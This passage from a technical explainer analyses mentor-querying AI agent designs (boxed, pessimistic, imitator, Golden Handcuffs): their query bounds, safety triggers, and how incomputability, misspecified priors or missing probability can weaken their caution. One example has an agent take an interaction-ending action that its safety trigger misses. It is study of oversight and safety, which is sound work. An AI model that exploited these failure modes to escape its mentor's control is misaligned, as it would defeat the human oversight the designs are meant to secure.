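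These gains add up to at most the entropy of the prior. If a hypothesis starts with weight $w$, the logarithm of its weight can rise by at most $\log(1/w)$ before the weight reaches 1, and the average of this limit over the prior is the entropy. This bounds the sum the agent expects under its own beliefs. Those beliefs are a mixture that includes the truth with weight $w(\mu)w(\pi^m)$, so the true expected sum is at most $1/(w(\mu)w(\pi^m))$ times the sum the agent expects.

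The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality converts a bound on the sum of the squared query probabilities into a bound on the expected number of queries. When the squares of $N$ probabilities add up to $C$, the sum of the probabilities is largest if they all equal $\sqrt{C/N}$. The expected number of queries is therefore at most $\sqrt{CN}$.

Suppose the true environment and the mentor's true policy each have a prior weight of 0.1, the entropy is 10 bits and $\kappa = 1$. Then $C$ is 1,000. On average, the mentor acts in at most about 32,000 of the first million episodes, or 3.2 per cent. For fewer than 1,000 episodes, the bound exceeds the number of episodes, so it gives no information.

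In 2019, Cohen and colleagues wrote that the theorem "essentially" makes $p_i$ shrink faster than $1/\sqrt i$ with probability 1. The journal version says the same about the expectation of $p_i$. Neither claim strictly follows, because a few large probabilities can occur among many small ones. For example, let the query probability be $1/k$ at episode $2^k$, for $k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, and 0 at all other episodes. The squares add up to about 1.64, but at episode $2^{20}$, roughly the millionth, the query probability is 5 per cent, about 50 times $1/\sqrt i$.

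The theorem does limit the number of such exceptions. With $C = 1{,}000$, the expected number of episodes with a query probability of 10 per cent or more is at most 100,000 over the agent's whole life, though these episodes could come at any time.

### Why the imitator's bound has a cube

The imitator asks with a probability $\theta_t$ equal to the disagreement among its plausible mentor-models. Cohen and colleagues prove that

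$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\;\le\; s,\qquad s=\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $\alpha$ is the threshold for plausible models and $w$ is the prior weight of the mentor's true policy.

Whenever the mentor acts, the imitator can check its models' predictions, and the squared errors of the plausible models on these checks have a finite expected total. A disagreement of $\theta_t$ adds about $\theta_t^2$ to this total, but only if the mentor acts, which happens with probability $\theta_t$, so the expected contribution is about $\theta_t^3$. The boxed agent does better because its query probability is proportional to the information it expects to gain. When the imitator's models disagree by 1 per cent, it queries 1 per cent of the time to gain information on the order of 0.01 per cent.

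The constants come from comparing the models with mixtures of them. For a mixture of the $n$ most probable models, the expected sum of squared errors is at most $6/w+3$. Each model in the plausible set has a share of at least $\alpha$ in the mixture where it is the least probable member, so its error can be about $1/\alpha$ times the mixture's, and its squared error about $1/\alpha^2$ times. The set has at most $1/\alpha$ members, which gives the remaining factor of $1/\alpha$. The proof isolates each model by comparing the mixtures with and without it, which multiplies the bound by 4, to $24/w+12$.

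For a fixed sum of cubes, the sum of the probabilities is again largest when they are all equal, so

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t<N}\theta_t\;\le\; s^{1/3}N^{2/3}.$$

Cohen and colleagues use this inequality in their proof that unlikely events stay unlikely. Their outline of the proof gives the growth as order $t^2$, which must be a slip, since $t$ steps can't contain more than $t$ queries.

With two actions, $w = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, $s$ is 120 million and the bound is about $493\,N^{2/3}$. The bound falls below $N$ only after 120 million steps. Over a trillion steps, it limits the mentor's share of the steps to 4.9 per cent.

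The travel-agency simulation, with 17 possible actions and 531,441 mentor-models, shows how loose the bound can be. If the models started with equal weight, $s$ is about $2\times10^{50}$, so the theorem gives no useful limit before that many steps. The imitator made only about 487 queries in the whole simulation.

Since $\alpha$ must be smaller than $w$, $s$ grows at least like $1/w^4$. As with the pessimistic agent, letting the mentor make every decision at first can raise $w$, but Cohen and colleagues point out that the effect depends on the false models. Suppose the true policy starts with a weight of one in a million. If each of the mentor's actions eliminates half of the competing weight, the true policy's weight reaches one half after about 20 actions. If there are instead a million equally weighted models and each false one deviates from the truth at a different step, this takes nearly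 a million actions.

### A limit without a rate

For the pessimistic agent, Cohen and Hutter prove only that the query probability goes to zero with probability 1. It follows that the expected number of queries divided by $N$ also goes to zero, but the theorem gives no number for any particular $N$.

The proof rests on the earlier theorem that no surviving pair of a world-model and a mentor-model can keep promising more than the agent earns. In outline, it runs as follows:

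1. The limits of the posterior weights add up to 1. After some step, a finite collection of surviving pairs therefore holds 99 per cent of the agent's belief.
2. Eventually, none of these pairs promises more than 0.001 above the agent's true value.
3. The agent's pessimistic value $Y$ is eventually at most 0.001 below its true value, because its plausible world-models come to predict the results of its own policy correctly.
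4. If the agent samples one of these pairs, the promised value $X$ is then at most 0.002 above $Y$. The agent asks only if the random number $Z$ is below 0.002. With $Z$ uniform between 0 and 2, this has a probability of 0.1 per cent.

The query probability is then at most about 1.1 per cent, including the 1 per cent chance of sampling some other pair. Repeating the argument with smaller margins brings this probability as close to zero as desired. Queries caused by a pessimistic value of exactly 0 stop after finitely many steps. The result depends on the performance theorem, so it has the same difficulty as that theorem's proof with plans the agent later abandons.

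Each "eventually" in this argument refers to a step that exists but that nobody can calculate. Cohen and Hutter write that they would have preferred finite bounds, but knew of none for agents in general environments except on errors in predicting the results of the agent's own behaviour. They add that traps make it impossible to bound an agent's loss relative to the best policy. They also mention that Vanessa Kosoy bounded this loss in 2019 for an agent with an expert mentor, in a setting that had the Markov property and where the agent started with a finite set of models.

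Traps are why the agent's loss has no bound, but they don't rule out a bound on queries, since the boxed agent has such a bound in equally general environments. One obstacle to bounding the pessimistic agent's queries is that it keeps asking the mentor while an unlikely disaster remains plausible, even if the mentor's next action would teach it almost nothing.

A variant of the earlier example, in which rewards might stop at any step, shows this. The true environment again has a prior weight of 0.5, but a billion models share the other half almost evenly, with slightly more weight on those in which rewards stop earlier. Each rewarding step rules out only one model, so with $\beta = 0.99$ the agent asks the mentor at each of the first 990 million steps.

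With a trillion models instead of a billion, the agent would ask the mentor at each of the first 990 billion steps, although $w(\mu)$ and $\beta$ would be the same. So no bound on the number of queries can hold if it depends only on these two numbers. The billion-model prior has an entropy of only 16 bits. If the boxed agent had the same beliefs about episodes instead of steps, already knew the mentor's policy and used $\kappa = 1$, its bound would be about 179,000 queries in a billion episodes.

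### Queries on a timetable

The Golden Handcuffs agent starts its rollouts with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, and each lasts $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. Adding up probability times length over the first $N$ steps, Ebtekar and Cohen find that the expected number of steps in rollouts is at most

$$\frac{N^{2/3}\ln N}{4(1-\gamma)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is less than $N$ only from about 100 million steps onward. The sum counts overlapping rollouts separately, but the agent never runs two at once, so the sum does not give the mentors' actual share of steps. Near step one million, a rollout lasts about 230 steps. The agent then waits about 99 steps on average for the next rollout, which has a 1 per cent chance of starting at each step. The mentors therefore act on about 230 of every 330 steps, or 70 per cent.

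The share falls slowly from there. These are the figures for $\gamma = 0.99$:

| Step | Chance that a rollout starts | Length of a rollout | Share of steps in rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | 10% | 115 | 93% |
| $10^6$ | 1% | 230 | 70% |
| $10^9$ | 0.1% | 345 | 26% |
| $5\times10^{10}$ | 0.027% | 411 | 10% |

At one decision per second, an agent would need nearly 1,600 years to reach the last row. A shorter horizon helps a great deal. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rollouts are a tenth as long, and the share falls to 10 per cent near step 15 million. Ebtekar and Cohen describe their agent as maximizing expected value "at almost all times". This is correct in the limit but could be badly misleading about the first few million steps.

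The safety trigger adds queries of its own, one step at a time. If the true rewards are never negative, the expected number of steps at which the predicted value is $-1$ or less satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\#\{t: V^*_\xi(h_{<t})\le -1\}\right]\;\le\;\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}.$$

This holds because models that predict a negative next reward lose weight each time the reward turns out not to be negative. Over the agent's whole life, the probabilities it gives to a negative next reward add up to at most $\ln(1/w(\mu))$ on average. If $w(\mu)$ is $2^{-100}$, this total is about 69, so the agent can consider a negative next reward at least 1 per cent likely on at most about 6,900 steps on average.

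For rewards $k$ steps ahead, the limit is $k$ times as large, because it takes $k$ steps to find out whether the alarm was false. Averaging over the agent's horizon multiplies the total by $1/(1-\gamma)$. The predicted value can be $-1$ only if the average probability of a negative reward (or of an end to all percepts) is at least $1/L$, so multiplying the total by $L$ gives the bound.

The proof handles one future step at a time, which avoids a problem that affects the 2020 agent. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that, under a universal prior, confidence that *all* future rewards will be non-negative can grow more slowly than any computable function. Confidence about the near future usually grows much sooner, and that is most of what an agent needs if it discounts later rewards.

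With $L = 1{,}000$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $w(\mu) = 2^{-100}$, the bound allows about 7 million safety queries. With $L = 2^{30}$, it allows about 7 trillion.

### Exponents and constants

| Agent | What counts as a query | Bound on expected queries in the first $N$ | Dependence on the prior | Left unbounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed (2019) | A whole episode | $\sqrt{CN}$ | $\sqrt{\mathrm{Ent}(w)/(w(\mu)w(\pi^m))}$ | The lifetime total, and how late a high query probability can occur |
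| Pessimistic (2020) | One step | None, but the share goes to zero | No bound from $w(\mu)$ and $\beta$ alone is possible | The number in the first $N$ steps, and the lifetime total |
| Imitator (2021) | One step | $s^{1/3}N^{2/3}$ | At least $w^{-4/3}$, since $\alpha < w$ | The lifetime total |
| Golden Handcuffs (2026) | One step, in a rollout or after a safety trigger | $\dfrac{N^{2/3}\ln N}{4(1-\gamma)}+\dfrac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\dfrac{1}{w(\mu)}$ | None for rollouts, $\ln(1/w(\mu))$ for safety triggers | The lifetime total of rollouts |

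The boxed agent has the best exponent, but this matters only once $N$ is large enough for the bound to be informative. Suppose the relevant prior weights are all $2^{-100}$. With an entropy of 100 bits and $\kappa = 1$, the boxed agent's bound falls below $N$ after about $10^{62}$ episodes. With two actions and $\alpha = w/100$, the imitator's bound does so after about $10^{128}$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L = 1{,}000$, the Golden Handcuffs bound does so after only a little over 100 million steps.

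The newest design has this advantage because most of its queries do not depend on what it has learned. Its rollouts become rarer on schedule even if the agent is still badly wrong about what its mentors could achieve. That ignorance weakens its performance bound instead, where $L^2$ makes the guarantee uninformative for far longer. The boxed agent and the imitator keep querying while they still have something to learn, so small prior weights make their query bounds worse.

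### Why the mentor may have to stay

An agent whose query probability tends to zero still keeps querying the mentor forever if the probabilities sum to infinity. This is certain for the Golden Handcuffs rollouts, because the sum of $t^{-1/3}$ diverges. The theorems about the boxed agent and the imitator don't rule out endless querying, and Cohen and colleagues say that theirs "allows infinite querying".

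The theorem allows the boxed agent to query the mentor with probability $1/i$ at episode $i$, because the squares of these probabilities have a finite sum. At that rate, the chance of at least one query between episode $n$ and episode $2n$ is one half, however large $n$ is. If the mentor left after a million episodes, there would be an even chance that the agent would have asked for help at least once in the next million.

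The effect of dismissing the mentor depends on the design. BoMAI can act without its mentor, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it would then no longer be guaranteed to improve further. The imitator defers to the mentor with some probability and has no action of its own to take in those cases, so without the mentor it would need a safe way to do nothing. The pessimistic agent would have the same problem whenever every plan has a pessimistic value of 0.

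The operators of a Golden Handcuffs agent could end its rollouts and lose only the performance guarantee, but someone must still take over when the safety trigger fires. If the theorem's assumptions hold, the trigger fires only finitely many times with probability 1, though nobody can tell from the history whether it has fired for the last time.

An imitator can finish its training if its environment restarts. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2014 method by Kshitij Judah and others, which requires on the order of $T\log(T^3/\varepsilon)$ answers from the mentor before the imitator can act alone for an episode of $T$ steps with an error rate below $\varepsilon$. For $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 1,800 answers, ignoring constant factors. The method assumes a nearly deterministic mentor and identical copies of the environment. Without restarts, a situation nobody has seen before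 can arise at any time.

For a human mentor, the number of interruptions may matter more than the number of steps the mentor decides. Cohen and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Ryan Hoque and others let an imitator keep querying the mentor until its estimated error was well below the level that first triggered a query. The mentor made more decisions in total but had to step in less often. Golden Handcuffs rollouts group queries in a similar way. In the first million steps, the agent starts fewer than 15,000 rollouts on average, although the mentors make most of the decisions.

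## What incomputability and idealized priors do to the guarantees

The query bounds and the theorems about safety and performance describe agents with beliefs that no real system could have, because no computer can calculate a universal prior, however fast it is. The proofs also assume that the truth has a positive prior weight. Many of their constants depend on the reference computer used to measure program length, and the probabilities in a universal prior can add up to less than one. The theorems rely on these idealizations to different degrees.

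### Why no program can calculate a universal prior

Computing the universal probability that a lamp will light up next requires adding up the weights of all programs that reproduce the history and then predict light. Running more programs for longer can only raise the total. But a program that has printed nothing for a million steps may print its prediction at the next step, or never. No algorithm can decide which for every program (the halting problem), so nobody can tell how far the total is from its final value.

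Bayes' rule makes matters worse, because it divides one rising total by another. Suppose the estimated weights for light and dark are both 0.02, which gives light a probability of 50 per cent. If the weight for light rises to 0.06, light's probability rises to 75 per cent. If the weight for dark then rises to 0.14, light's probability falls to 30 per cent. Wyeth and Hutter note that updating often destroys computability from below.

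A quantity is limit-computable if a program can produce an endless series of guesses that converges on the right value, even if there is never a way to tell how close a guess is. In a 2018 paper, Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI is not even limit-computable. This is because AIXI must choose exactly the best action, and the estimates for two equally good actions can keep overtaking each other forever.

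They also showed that limit-computable agents can come within any chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of AIXI's value. Such an agent can keep its provisional choice until another action looks better by more than $\varepsilon$, so it stops switching once its estimates have settled.

A real agent has to act before its estimates converge. This matters for the Golden Handcuffs agent because no program can decide whether its safety trigger should fire. Suppose a short program halts exactly at the present moment but takes a billion steps, and the agent gives up on each program after a million. The agent will miss the loss that this program should add to its forecast, and may act when a mentor should have taken over. The safety theorem holds with certainty for the ideal agent, but unfinished calculations can make a real one less cautious.

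### A model class limited by time and memory

The 2020 design avoids incomputability by considering only world-models that a program can simulate within chosen limits on time and memory. The pseudocode in the appendix to Cohen and Hutter's paper shows roughly how much computation the design needs.

When searching for the plausible set, the algorithm uses the prior weight of all unchecked models as an upper limit on their contribution to the total weight. For example, suppose the two leading models have a combined unnormalized weight of 0.33, the other checked models have 0.01, and the unchecked ones have at most 0.05. The leaders' share is then at least 0.33/0.39, or 85 per cent, which is too little for $\beta = 0.9$. If further checks reduce the unchecked weight to 0.01 and add only 0.002 to the checked total, the leaders' share is at least 94 per cent and the search can stop.

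Planning takes far more computation. The algorithm looks $\log_\gamma \varepsilon$ steps ahead and considers every possible sequence of actions and percepts. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 459 steps. Even with only two actions and two possible percepts, this gives about $10^{276}$ sequences. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.5 reduces the horizon to 7 steps and the number of sequences to 16,384.

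Even one probability can take a long time to calculate, because the class requires only that a program can simulate the world-model using random bits. Without a shortcut, finding a percept's exact probability means trying every string of bits the program might read, and 100 random bits allow about $10^{30}$ strings. Cohen and Hutter concede that their agent is tractable only with a very simple model class.

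The time limits also determine which events the precedent theorem covers. If simulating $t$ steps may take time proportional to $t$, each check for an event must finish in constant time, which is too short to read a long history. If the limit is proportional to $t^2$, each check can read the whole history a fixed number of times. Under either limit, the theorem does not cover events that take exponential time to recognise, as some delayed harms might.

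The precedent theorem requires a copy of the true environment that also checks for the event, and this copy takes longer to run. Cohen and Hutter's sets of limits always allow for the extra time, but a real computer has a fixed limit. If a machine allows a billion operations per step and the true environment uses nearly all of them, the guarantee would hold only for events that the machine can check with the operations left over.

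### When the truth is not in the class

The assumption that the truth has a positive prior weight is called realizability. For an example where it fails, suppose a fair coin determines the rewards, but the agent has only two world-models, which give heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.6 model by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Once there have been twelve more heads than tails, the agent is 99.2 per cent sure of the 0.6 model.

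Over endless flips of a fair coin, heads and tails each take a lead of twelve infinitely often. The agent therefore keeps switching between being almost certain of one model and almost certain of the other, although each model's probability of heads is off by ten percentage points. Each time the lead reaches twelve, the plausible set of a pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.99$ contains only one model, which is false.

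Most of the results about mentor-querying agents depend on realizability:

| Design | Results that need the truth in the class | Results that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed agent (2019) | Mentor-level reward, vanishing queries, eventual benignity | None of the main theorems |
| Pessimistic agent (2020) | Mentor-level reward, vanishing queries, respect for precedent | None of the main theorems |
| Imitator (2021) | The bound on queries, the bound on rare events | None of the main theorems |
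| Golden Handcuffs (2026) | The performance bound, the bound on safety queries | The safety theorem, the bound on rollouts |

For the imitator, realizability means that the model class contains the mentor's policy. Without realizability, the Golden Handcuffs agent keeps its safety theorem, but there is no bound on how often its safety trigger fires, so the mentors might have to act almost all the time.

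A universal class includes every world that a program can simulate, but this may not solve the problem when the mentor's policy depends on the agent. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that the standard theory treats an agent's policy as separate from the world. A real agent runs on a computer inside the world, where people and other agents form beliefs about it. Suppose the mentor asks a copy of a universal agent for advice before acting. The mentor's policy then depends on a calculation that no program can carry out, so a class of computable policies may not contain it.

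Limiting computing time does not remove this difficulty. An agent that runs many world-models at each step needs more time than any one of them, so a world-model that also simulated the agent's own computer would usually exceed the limit.

Game theorists call the required property a grain of truth. It is hard to achieve when agents predict each other, because each agent's prediction depends on the other's, without end. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles, an idealized device that Benja Fallenstein and others described in 2015. A reflective oracle answers questions about the probable output of programs that may consult the oracle, and can answer at random in borderline cases.

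For example, a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite of the answer. It would output 0 after a definite yes and 1 after a definite no, so either answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and neither answer is false. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use the same device for an agent that predicts its own future rewards, which depend on its policy, which in turn depends on its predictions. They note that this requires the agent to be able to choose at random between equally good actions.

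Reflective oracles restore a grain of truth in theory, but no program can compute one. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe also predict their own actions, so they treat those actions as evidence about the world. In the mentor-querying designs, the agent's policy cancels out of Bayes' rule. Any proof that relies on this cancellation would need checking for agents that predict their own actions.

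### The choice of reference computer

Any universal computer can run another's programs by using a fixed translation program, so program lengths on two reference computers differ by at most the length of that translation program. The choice of computer therefore has a limited effect on prediction. If a different computer makes the true environment's program 1,000 bits longer, the bound on the total squared error of the agent's predictions over its whole life rises by $1{,}000 \ln 2$, about 693.

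A poor choice of reference computer can weaken caution exponentially. Suppose the computer has a compact language for ordinary physics that can't express a world where all reward suddenly ends, and every program outside that language needs an extra 1,000 bits. The computer is still universal, but worlds that end in disaster after some unprecedented event start with around $2^{-1000}$ of the weight they could have had. Experience can't correct the ratio before the event, because until then these worlds agree with the ordinary one. To compensate, the 2020 agent would need $1-\beta$ to be about $2^{1000}$ times smaller, and the Golden Handcuffs agent would need $L$ to be about $2^{1000}$ times larger.

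The dogmatic prior is an example of how the choice of reference computer can lock an agent into a bad policy. Here, an agent with an unlucky choice of reference computer seems to behave normally until it does something new.

Designers could work out some of the constants. The constant in the Golden Handcuffs theorem comes from a specific instruction that combines two programs, and for a given computer the designers could write out that instruction and count its bits. They could do the same for any event they can describe, but they would still have to guess for catastrophes nobody has described.

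### Why "never" takes so long to learn

The halting problem is also why a universal agent's confidence that nothing bad will *ever* happen can grow more slowly than any computable function. Ebtekar and Cohen credit this observation to the 2020 paper.

Suppose the true reward is 0.7 at every step. For each program $p$, the agent's class includes a world-model that runs $p$ for one step at each time step and predicts a reward of 0.7 until $p$ halts and $-L$ from then on. The model predicts everything perfectly until $p$ halts, so its weight doesn't fall before then.

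Suppose the agent's doubt about the entire future shrank at a known, computable rate. Anyone could then find out whether $p$ ever halts by calculating the step by which the total doubt must be smaller than the weight of the model for $p$, and running $p$ until then. If $p$ were going to halt later, its model would still predict a disaster, and the total doubt would be at least that model's weight. So if $p$ had not halted by that step, it never would. Since the halting problem is undecidable, no such rate exists. Limiting the models' computing time doesn't help, because each of these models needs to run only one step of $p$ at a time.

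Doubt about the near future is better behaved than doubt about "never" because each program halts at most once. A program that halts at step $10^{100}$ adds to the agent's doubt about "never" from the start, but not yet to its doubt about the next thousand steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L = 2^{30}$, even a certain, endless loss lowers the present value by less than 1 if it begins more than about 2,070 steps from now.

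The Golden Handcuffs agent benefits from this because it averages over its models. The 2020 agent is more exposed because its plausible set must cover a share $\beta$ of its total belief, including its belief about the distant future. Many unlikely models of that future can together keep it deferring to its mentor, as in the example with a billion possible stopping points.

### Probability that goes missing

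A program in a universal class may stop making predictions, so its probabilities can sum to less than 1. For example, it might assign a probability of 0.5 to a lamp lighting up and 0.3 to it staying dark, leaving 0.2 unassigned. Mathematicians call such an incomplete distribution a semimeasure.

One interpretation is that the missing 0.2 is the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this with an environment with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives a reward of 2 with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends the interaction. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the next, and so on. Always choosing the first action is worth 1, while always choosing the second is worth 2/3 if no reward follows the end, so the agent avoids the second action.

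They consider it just as natural to interpret the gap as ignorance. The world goes on, but the model doesn't specify how the missing probability is divided among the possible outcomes, so the agent considers every probability distribution that could fill the gap. The Choquet integral gives the lowest expected value among these distributions. For an agent that earns 1 if the lamp lights up and 0 otherwise, this value is 0.5, because the worst case assigns all the missing probability to the lamp staying dark.

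When 0 is the lowest possible reward, both interpretations give the same value, because the worst continuation gives no reward. But in the example with two actions, the lowest possible reward is 1. The worst continuation then gives a reward of 1 at every later step, which makes the second action worth 4/3. The agent now prefers the action it avoided under the death interpretation, so the caution of a worst-case rule depends on how low the lowest possible reward is.

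Negative rewards create the opposite problem. Wyeth and Hutter cite a 2016 finding by Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter that an agent with only negative rewards can become suicidal, because death ends its losses. This problem could arise for the Golden Handcuffs agent because its models can predict rewards down to $-L$, while Ebtekar and Cohen count missing rewards as 0 for simplicity. Suppose every ordinary action looks worth $-1{,}000$, but one action seems certain to end the interaction. The agent values that action at 0, so the safety trigger doesn't fire and the agent takes it.

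Their safety theorem still applies to simple unprecedented events, and they expect their results to hold for any default between $-L$ and 1. They also suggest a variant in which all predicted rewards lie between 0 and 1 and every missing reward counts as $-L$, so the agent's caution comes directly from its models' failure to make predictions.

The pessimistic value also has a technical advantage. Wyeth and Hutter show that a program can approximate it from below, so early estimates are never too high, provided that utilities are never negative and meet some technical conditions. This advantage can disappear once the agent updates on its history.

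They also acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism. An optimist could assign the missing probability in the lamp's distribution to light and get 0.7. Solomonoff's normalization ignores programs that make no prediction and rescales the rest, which gives 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Wyeth and Hutter suggest looking for a normalization with a better philosophical basis. A possible argument for pessimism is that an agent can arrange good outcomes only in situations it understands, so the outcomes it can't predict will tend to be worse than those it can. That would justify some caution, but not the assumption that the worst will happen.

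The main Golden Handcuffs design does not need this assumption. A program that switches to the best possible reward at a novel moment is about as short as one that switches to the worst, so the agent treats the two switches as about equally likely. The possible loss outweighs the possible gain only because the designers made the loss much larger.

### Attempts at approximation

Researchers have built computable approximations to AIXI since at least 2011, when Joel Veness and others published one that uses Monte Carlo methods. These methods try out a random sample of possible futures instead of all of them. Sampling makes planning feasible, but the Golden Handcuffs agent depends on very rare futures. In the earlier example, it assigned a probability of about one in four million to an enormous loss. A planner that samples 10,000 futures would have a 0.24 per cent chance of including that loss.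 An approximation would have to deliberately search for disasters, much as the trained adversary in Cohen's essay does.

Kim and Lee's agent learns to predict the total reward that will follow each action, without planning or simulating the world. They prove that the ideal version eventually comes close to optimal behaviour in every environment of its class, and they tested a computable approximation. But the agent has no mentor and explores by taking random actions at a fixed rate. If it explores 1 per cent of the time and has ten actions, then at every step it has at least a 0.1 per cent chance of taking each action, including any fatal one.

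Experiments with cautious agents have used much simpler settings than the theory covers. In the simulations of the travel agency and the exploding bandit, the researchers could list every hypothesis and knew that the truth was among them, so they tested the decision rules with most of the idealizations still in place. Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiment with the Golden Handcuffs agent and name computable approximations as a direction for future work.

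Ebtekar and Cohen cite *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, a 2025 paper by Yinglun Xu and others, as evidence that engineers can train pessimism into neural networks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using a second model, called a reward model, that predicts how people would rate its answers. Thomas Coste and others train several reward models and maximize the lowest score. In both cases, the pessimism concerns the reward for an answer. The 2020 agent is also pessimistic about how its actions will affect the world, and it has a mentor who can take over.

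William Saunders and others came closer to a working mentor in 2018. In their system, a human blocked catastrophic actions until a trained overseer could take over, and the agent received a negative reward for each blocked action. The overseer had to recognise every catastrophe, whereas a Golden Handcuffs mentor only has to know a safe action.

### Do neural networks approximate universal induction?

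Ebtekar and Cohen suggest a shorter route to a practical agent. They cite recent work that attributes the success of deep neural networks to how well they approximate Solomonoff's universal induction. One of these papers, by Chris Mingard and others, argues that deep networks have a built-in preference for simple explanations. If this work is right, engineers might be able to adapt existing machine learning methods to build a Golden Handcuffs agent.

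Such a preference would help explain why networks generalize well, but the safety theorem also relies on explanations to which the agent assigns a very low probability but does not rule out. Ordinary training does almost nothing to make a network keep them. If a disaster with a probability of one in four million never happens in the data, a network that rules it out improves its score by about 0.0000003 bits per prediction. Two networks could therefore predict equally well on every test, even if only one of them would hesitate before an unprecedented action.

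Training data also contains no reward of $-L$, so the designers would have to teach the network to expect a loss it has never seen. The network's architecture and training take the place of the reference computer in determining what counts as simple. Nobody knows how many bits such a network would need to describe a given catastrophe, so the designers can't use the theorem to choose $L$ for it.
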